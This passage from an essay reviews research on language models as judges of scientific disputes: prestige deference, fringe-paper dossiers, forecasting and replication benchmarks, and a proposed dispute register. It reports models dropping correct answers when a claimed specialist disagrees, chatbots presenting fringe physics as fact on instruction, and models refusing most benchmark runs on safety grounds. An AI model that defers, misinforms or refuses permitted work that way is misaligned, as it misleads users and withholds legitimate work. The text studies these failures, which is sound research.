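| Passage supplied | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
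|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct evidence plus contradictions | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Only conflicting evidence | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

In the third row, the researchers kept every correct sentence and added negated versions of half of them. Surprisingly, confidence hardly changed. It also held up in a further test with as many negated sentences as correct ones.

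This result is a good reason to check whether a model would ignore the failed replications in the XMRV dossier. Every dossier contains contradictory evidence, so ignoring it would be a serious fault in a judge of scientific disputes. But the result doesn't show that a model would do this, because the models answered most of these questions correctly with no passage at all, so they could often tell which sentences were false. A reader in 1926 could not tell which evidence on continental drift was false.

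Irrelevant passages lowered confidence even more than conflicting ones did, though they should have had no effect. Passages from an entirely different field lowered it less. Padding a dossier with related but useless material could therefore lower a model's confidence for no good reason.

The measure is flawed because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the passage could change that answer. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% without help to 93% when every step of the supplied working was wrong, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It had presumably followed the bad working to a new answer, so its higher confidence doesn't mean it ignored the passage. Asking models how confident they are in one fixed claim avoids this problem.

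Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker versions of evidence that contained the right answer. The stronger version might come from an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, or from a controlled experiment instead of an eyewitness. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence, as it should. But more reputable sources made the models' answers slightly less accurate even as they raised confidence.

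### An expert who disagrees

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) isolated the effect of prestige. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. The researchers then asked each model to reconsider. In one version an anonymous assistant disagreed without giving a reason, and in another an assistant that specialized in the field did the same. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when it was a specialist.

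Changing an answer is good if the first one was wrong. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is correct, and the model changes correct answers at rate *h* and wrong ones at rate *b*. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

which is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 90% must therefore be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. In a later test where the dissenter also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini began at 91.8%. It corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers, and lost 19.7 percentage points of accuracy.

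None of the five models met the condition in the main experiment, and expert disagreement lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The table compares the specialist with the anonymous dissenter to show how much of the drop came from the word "specialized".

| Model | Change in reversals (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
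| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

The accuracy changes for Mistral and Claude could be due to chance. Prestige made four of the five models change their answers more often, but it clearly made only two of them less accurate.

In the cleanest comparison, both dissenters gave the same two-sentence argument, but the specialist label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely reversed a bare answer and was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall when an expert disagreed. Stated reliability also affected reversals. Adding that the specialist "may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%.

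Some deference is reasonable. If a judge is 90% sure of her answer and an independent expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees, her odds should fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, a credence of 69%. She should keep her verdict but hold it less firmly, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of reversals. Tang and Lin recorded a score for "yes" against "no" in the two open-weight models. If the score is read as log-odds, the specialist's disagreement cut Llama's odds on its first answer by a factor of about 5 and Mistral's by about 220. Llama's drop would be appropriate if the specialist were right 84% of the time, but Mistral's would require a specialist who is right 99.5% of the time.

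The specialist in this experiment was a single AI assistant that contradicted every answer the model gave. This is more like Linus Pauling rejecting quasicrystals than a whole profession rejecting continental drift. The results suggest that a famous name in a dossier will shift many models' judgments somewhat, so a tester should write one version of the dossier with the name and one without.

### What physicists know about a fringe paper

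The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that models lack something more basic than resistance to prestige, namely access to the conversations from which experts learn which papers to take seriously. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge forms in conversation within small groups of experts who trust each other, and that much of it reaches print only later. A language model has only the printed record, where a fringe paper can look just like a good one.

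Their main evidence is a survey that Collins carried out around the end of 2010 and reported in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. A university physicist had sent him a published paper arguing that the existing detectors could never find gravitational waves, because the detectors' light travels through a vacuum. Detectors of this kind found gravitational waves in 2015. Collins sent the paper to a dozen specialists, and ten replied. One said the author plainly knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of the ten intended to study it further. Eight had never heard of the journal, and nine had never heard of the author. Several noticed that he mostly cited himself and a few obscure journals. Others recognised an attack on relativity of a kind that physicists had stopped answering decades earlier. Only one said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds.

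Outsiders could not easily copy this judgment. An experienced physicist from another field searched for the author online and found no obvious warning signs. Collins had spent decades among these physicists, but he didn't know whether it mattered that he had never heard of the journal.

He also describes a case where reading without this knowledge did harm. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, decided not to distribute the drug AZT, which reduces the risk that pregnant women pass HIV to their babies. Mbeki urged members of parliament to read the large literature on the internet about its dangers, but by then almost no mainstream scientist doubted the use of such drugs in pregnancy.

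In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tried to demonstrate the danger by making two customised versions of GPT-5.1 and giving each one ten papers from viXra, a server for physics outside the mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that governs the strength of electromagnetism and that nobody has derived from theory. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary GPT-5.1 averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, the ordinary version averaged 7.8, while the fringe version got mostly zeros for fluent answers claiming that the constant follows from packed spheres or the golden ratio.

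Collins and colleagues had told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. The low marks therefore show that a model will follow instructions to present fringe science as fact, which matters for anyone who uses a chatbot that a stranger has set up. They don't show whether a model would accept the papers without those instructions. To test that, the researchers would have needed a third version with the same papers and a neutral instruction.

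### Can a dossier replace this knowledge?

The physicists in the survey were mainly deciding what to read. One had about 800 promising papers waiting in a folder, and nobody with that much to read can check every attack on relativity. Someone judging a dossier doesn't have to make that choice, because the tester has already chosen the claim and collected the evidence. The judge therefore needs less of the social knowledge that Collins describes, but may still need some to tell which laboratories are careful.

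Much of that knowledge can go into the dossier. A compiler can record how many specialists know the journal, how often the author cites his own work compared with a typical paper in the field, and whether anyone else has repeated his results. The comparison matters because Collins admits that he cites himself about as often in his own paper as the fringe author does in his. In place of the complaint that attacks on relativity are out of date, the compiler can list experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in all directions. A paper's style, which put off at least one of the physicists, is harder to record. Collins thinks that experts could help outsiders judge what they find online by explaining their criteria.

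Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, because mainstream physics gives fringe ideas so little space. They object that a judge who relied on such statistics would reject every new idea. That is a fair criticism of a model that only counts opinions, but a model can also reason about evidence that nobody has discussed in print. Collins and Thorne doubt this, and argue that models fail when a question has no written discussion behind it. In April 2025 they asked twenty models about the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant tries to win a car and avoid the goats, but set it after an apocalypse. All ten people whose answers they kept considered that survivors might prefer a goat. None of the models did, and all twenty gave the textbook answer. The models may have taken it as a question about probability. More recent evidence counts against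 Collins and Thorne's argument, since the strongest models Zhao and colleagues tested accepted newly altered laws of physics about as readily as the textbook ones.

Social criteria also do badly on the disputes in this kind of test. A judge who relied on reputation would have rejected Wegener's and Marshall's claims and accepted the one about XMRV. But famous cases like these are weak evidence of how well reputation works on ordinary manuscripts. It probably works very well for most of those that physicists receive.

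A scientist's reputation may be a better guide to whether a claim is worth examining than to whether it is true. Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves started the field, was eminent enough that physicists examined two of his later unorthodox claims before rejecting both.

A tester could measure how much the social facts help by giving a model the dossier with and without them. If they improve its scores on obscure claims sampled from old journals, Collins is right that evidence alone isn't enough. If they only make the model more sceptical of every dissenter, right or wrong, it does better without them.

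### When the experts are right

None of these studies includes a scientific consensus that later turned out to be wrong. When a user doubts that vaccines are safe, a model will defend vaccines whether it follows experts, weighs the evidence or has simply memorized the answer. Experiments like Cheon's can identify a model that is contrarian or gives in to its user, but they can't distinguish between the three kinds of model above.

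The same design would be more informative for a claim that experts got wrong. A tester could use an ulcer dossier that ends in 1988, after Marshall's trial of killing the bacterium, and have the user doubt that acid is the main cause. The tester would not ask the model to pretend it is 1988. A model that responds to doubt by defending whatever experts believe would argue harder for acid, while one that weighs evidence would give the same credence whether or not the user sounded sceptical.

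Tang and Lin's condition for useful changes of mind also applies to dissenting claims. Suppose a model sides with the experts at first, then reads the dissenters' evidence and accepts 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. If half the claims in the test are true, its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. If only one in twenty is true, its accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. To gain accuracy in the second case, the model would have to accept true claims at more than nineteen times the rate of false ones. Testers should therefore publish the two rates separately, so that readers can work out the effect for whatever share of true claims they think realistic.

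## Predictions of scientific results that no model has seen

A tester can avoid hindsight leakage by asking about results that appeared after a model's training ended. Those results aren't in the training data, so the tester doesn't need to disguise names or instruct the model to ignore the outcome. Such an instruction leaves about half of the leakage in place. The drawback is that few new results concern a claim that most experts reject.

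Knowledge cutoffs are also inexact. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, lists two for Claude Opus 4.6, May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data. Scientists often describe results in preprints and talks before publishing them. A careful tester compares the later cutoff with the earliest date on which anyone could have learned the result.

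### Which findings will appear

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific findings and AI benchmark records from January 2024 to March 2026. Depending on the question, the model has to predict whether a specific finding will appear by a given date, choose which of four methods will produce it, propose a method, or predict when the finding will appear.

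The table shows each model's accuracy on findings from after its cutoff, and the change in percentage points from its accuracy on earlier findings. No change is given for GPT-4o and Llama because their cutoffs fall before 2024.

| Model | Yes/no | Change | Multiple choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | −1.2 | 79.2% | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | +3.1 | 69.9% | −6.3 |
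| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | −0.8 | 58.9% | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | | 53.0% | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | +5.0 | 46.6% | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | | 43.4% | |

The yes/no scores are about the 50% that guessing would give, but the questions are doubtful. To create questions with the answer "no", a language model altered real findings until the papers' abstracts no longer supported them. One paper had found that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms matter more than the oxide underneath. The altered question was whether a method would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The official answer is no because the abstract doesn't mention that size, but nothing in the abstract contradicts the claim either.

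Wu and colleagues also let models search the web without a date limit on a random sample of 500 findings. GPT-5.4 got 96% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 60% of the yes/no questions. If a model can't answer a question even when it can look up the paper, the question is a poor test of foresight.

The multiple-choice scores are more informative, because looking up the paper improved them a great deal, and remembering it should have helped too. Yet accuracy was only 3 to 6 points lower on findings from after the cutoff than on earlier ones. Unless the later findings were easier, the models remembered few of the earlier papers well enough to use them. This is encouraging for tests on obscure claims from old journals, but we can't infer much from it about continental drift, which a model has read about thousands of times.

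All six models were overconfident on the yes/no questions, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16 to 31 percentage points. The doubtful labels probably account for some of this gap. On multiple choice, the gap was 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at least 20 for the other four.

Models also tended to predict that findings would appear later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. This is partly because Wu and colleagues chose only findings that had appeared by March 2026, so a model with a cutoff of August 2025 could be at most about seven months too early but any number of years too late. A separate set of questions about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%. The models predicted that month when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83%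 in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

People correctly answered 73% of yes/no questions about 100 findings on AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the results were public and told them to skip any they recognised. Prior knowledge of the results may still have raised the human scores, whereas the study's design keeps it from affecting the models' scores.

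### What an experiment will show

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues gave models descriptions of real experiments and asked them to predict the results. The 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant fields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting all the others wrong would give roughly 10 to 13% overall. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard with 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%, while GPT-5.2 had 20.6%. All three models have since been superseded.

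The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could answer. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave. A judge of scientific disputes needs to know when it can't answer, because some dossiers don't contain enough evidence to decide.

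Models scored about 3 points higher on average when experts supplied relevant background facts. Even facts that a model could state when asked directly helped. When models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell. Someone compiling a dossier should therefore spell out common knowledge of the period instead of relying on the model to recall it.

Tests of this kind expire. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so its training text may include every SciPredict paper from 2025. Newer models need newer questions, and their results so far are mixed:

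- *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from August, tests predictions of chemical reactions. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 52% of the time and Claude Fable 5 62%. If the reactions were split evenly between two outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than guessing.
- *TasteVal* (2026), from October, asks models to predict the scores of AI research experiments. They have closed half the gap between assuming that the last score will repeat and the smallest achievable error.
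- *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), from November, reveals the result of a laboratory experiment only after the model commits to a prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused most of their runs on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A dossier on XMRV could trigger similar refusals.

The most impressive results come from economics. In November 2026, Vivalt gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and compared the models' forecasts with the results published later. On 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcome. The error would have been 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Some of this error comes from chance in the studies. On the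 effects for which Vivalt could subtract that part, Astra's error was 0.0145, less than half the 0.032 for predicting the average.

The models Vivalt tested were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six, 75 to 83% of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained 80%. For the oldest model, GPT-5.1, the figure was 65%. The poor calibration in SciPredict may therefore be due to its older models or its harder questions.

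Leakage doesn't seem to explain this success. The models had no web access, and Vivalt asked them to report any result they remembered. They reported results for some papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their results had come out early, but for none of the papers in the test. They also still beat the average after Vivalt removed the papers they had forecast most accurately. However, most of these effects are small, and economists may have expected them too. A model can do well here by predicting what a typical economist would, which wouldn't help with a claim that typical experts get wrong.

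### Citations and awards

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in January 2026 on how the research community would respond to new work. The benchmark has more than 30,000 questions about which of four papers on language technology will get the most citations, whether a paper will win an award, what a researcher will study next, and how well AI models will score on benchmarks. The models could search a frozen collection of older evidence but not the internet.

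Ye and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration. The award question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. On papers from after the cutoff, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.6%, while GPT-5.2 scored 28.7%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0%, possibly because it ran out of turns before answering. Seven of the eleven models did better on new papers than on old ones. Memory would produce the opposite pattern, so the two sets probably differ in other ways. Letting models search the older evidence raised accuracy on citations by about 10 points but made little difference on awards.

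Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of good scientific judgment. Suppose a model in 1983 had to predict which submissions the Australian conference would accept. The correct prediction for Marshall's work on ulcers was rejection, and a model that could predict the profession's tastes well would have given that answer confidently. If developers trained the model on such predictions, it would learn to rate a true claim lower because experts disliked it.

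Citations have a similar problem, because researchers who ignore a sound dissenter won't cite her, and a false claim can collect citations from everyone who refutes it. For example, every laboratory that failed to find XMRV had reason to cite the paper that reported it. Ye and colleagues also counted citations in November 2025 for papers published that year, which favours immediately popular work. They acknowledge that citations and awards can miss important work that is slow to have an effect or appears outside the mainstream.

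Experimental outcomes don't depend on the field's approval. For example, a committee's decision to deny a physicist a prize doesn't change how much heat her experimental cell gives off. Scientific fashion can still influence which experiments get funded and published, so a test based on published experiments may include few that could vindicate an unpopular claim.

### Which published findings replicate

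Replications come closer to a test of dissent, because a failed replication supports anyone who doubted the original finding. They also let a tester pair an old claim with a new outcome, because even if the model has read the original paper, it can't have read the result of an unpublished replication.

The Center for Open Science, a US research organisation, ran a public competition from 2025 to 2026 in which teams used automated methods to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The figures below come from its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The last column compares how often claims replicated in the fifth that teams rated most likely to replicate and the fifth they rated least likely.

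| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap between top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, no team did better than someone who answered 50% every time. The later results are better, but they overstate how well the teams did because each team is listed with its best set of predictions.

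The decline in round three seems to come more from worse calibration than from being less able to separate good claims from bad ones. Teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected about 55% of the new claims to replicate, as before. There were also only 41 new claims, and they came from a different project, on health behaviour.

People still seem to be better than AI at predicting which claims will replicate. The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that a claim that replicated was rated higher than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The median team's AI predictions reached 0.66 in the second round, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports 0.76 for both prediction markets and structured group discussions, though on only 37 replications of different claims.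 In The New York Times (2026), Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science called the AI predictions "still not that impressive".

A model should also have to beat simple statistics. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found that a statistical measure of a study's chance of replicating had a Brier score of 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 for prediction markets. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, automated predictions should consistently score below 0.20 before anyone relies on them.

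Whether a replication has succeeded can depend on the definition of success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen definitions to its replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could make either a believer's or a sceptic's predictions look right.

### A register of live disputes

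A register of live disputes would record models' credences before anyone knows the outcome. Nobody seems to have set one up for AI models. An entry on continental drift, had a register existed in 1926, might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The continents have moved thousands of kilometres relative to one another |
| Expert opinion | Of fourteen symposium authors, seven against, five for, two in between |
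| Evidence | The dossier, frozen on 31 December 1926 |
| Judge | The model's exact version, instructions and knowledge cutoff |
| Credence | 25%, with the date |
| Settlement | Nine in ten new textbooks agree, and a physical measurement supports them |
| Short-term question | By 1940, will better surveys show Greenland moving west by over 5 metres a year? |
| Review | Every five years |

The settlement rule has to rely partly on later opinion because it can't specify the decisive evidence in advance. Nobody in 1926 could have foreseen magnetic stripes on the sea floor. The register should therefore list the people who will apply the rule. The short-term question can be more exact. The Danish survey would have settled it in 1936 with the answer no, and even a judge who thought drift likely could have predicted that answer.

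Claims that may never be settled don't belong in a register. For example, 'Oumuamua has left the inner solar system, so astronomers may never get a measurement that shows whether it was artificial.

The main problem is that disputes can take decades to settle. The dispute over continental drift took about forty years to settle after the 1926 symposium, and the one over the ulcer bacterium took about ten after Marshall and Warren's main study. Suppose 3% of open disputes are settled each year (an invented rate). Of 100 disputes in the test, about 14 would be settled after five years and 26 after ten, and it would take about 23 years to settle half.

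The first disputes to be settled may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 5 of the register's 100 claims are true, and that true claims are settled at 6% a year and false ones at 2%. After five years, about 13% of the settled claims would be true, compared with 5% of the whole register. A model that favoured dissenters would seem more accurate than it is. The tester should publish the open entries alongside the settled ones and not draw conclusions from the early results alone.

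By then, nobody will be using the models of 2026. Saving the models would help more than saving only their answers. An open-weight model stored today will be a historical language model in 2050, and a far more capable one than TypewriterLM. Testers could try it on any dispute settled after its cutoff, including ones nobody thought to register. The register would still have an advantage, because someone chose its cases without knowing how they would end.

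Some mistakes show up before a dispute is settled. By the rules of probability, a judge's credence now must equal the average of the credences she expects to have after the next result:

credence now = P(success) × credence after success + P(failure) × credence after failure

Suppose a model assigns a claim a 30% probability and the next trial a 40% chance of success. It also answers that the claim's probability would be 80% after a success and 20% after a failure. These answers are inconsistent, because the expected probability after the trial is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%, and it should equal the current 30%. But passing this check doesn't show that a model has good judgment, because a model that always answers 50% would also pass.

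### Judging the reasoning

People can also judge the quality of the reasoning while the answer is still unknown. In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) held a competition for methods of using AI to investigate difficult questions, with about $200,000 in prizes and a deadline of 19 July. The three cases were where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, and whether eggs are good for people. FLF regards the collider question as essentially closed, so only the other two are unsettled.

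The judges assess an entry's method rather than its verdict. FLF's criteria include whether the entry would help someone reason better about the case, and whether its method works on other cases and improves as AI improves. FLF asks for work that records who made each claim, what supports it and what the objections are. A reader could then find the step where two investigators disagree, even if neither can prove the other wrong.

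The COVID-19 case shows why that would be useful. In early 2024, Saar Wilf and Peter Miller debated the virus's origin for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that it had come from animals. Six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Smaller disagreements can compound into a gap like this. If two analysts weigh ten pieces of evidence and their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 200 each time, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. A method that displayed the ten ratios side by side would at least show them where they disagree.

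Judges may still prefer an argument because it is well organised or agrees with what they already think. Li and colleagues' forecasting experiment showed that a good argument doesn't prove the model used it. FLF could partly check its judges by including closed cases, or by planting a known error in a collection of evidence and seeing which methods find it.

### Old cases and live ones

| | Old disputes | Live disputes |
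|---|---|---|
| Outcome | known now | unknown, perhaps for decades |
| Could the model remember it? | yes | no |
| Could the outcome bias the compiler? | yes | no |
| Can testers use the case on future models? | yes, but leakage remains | only until the outcome enters their training text |
| Main gap in existing tests | no large, fair set of cases | hardly any cases with expert opposition |

A tester could fill the gap in the last column without waiting decades by asking specialists to predict the results of experiments that are about to run. The tester would keep the experiments where at least two-thirds of the specialists expect the same result, and give the model each experiment's plan and both sides' reasons. If the majority is wrong about one experiment in five, a hundred experiments would provide about twenty cases where the minority was right, probably within a few years. The tester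 must score the model on all hundred so that it can't do well by always siding with the minority.
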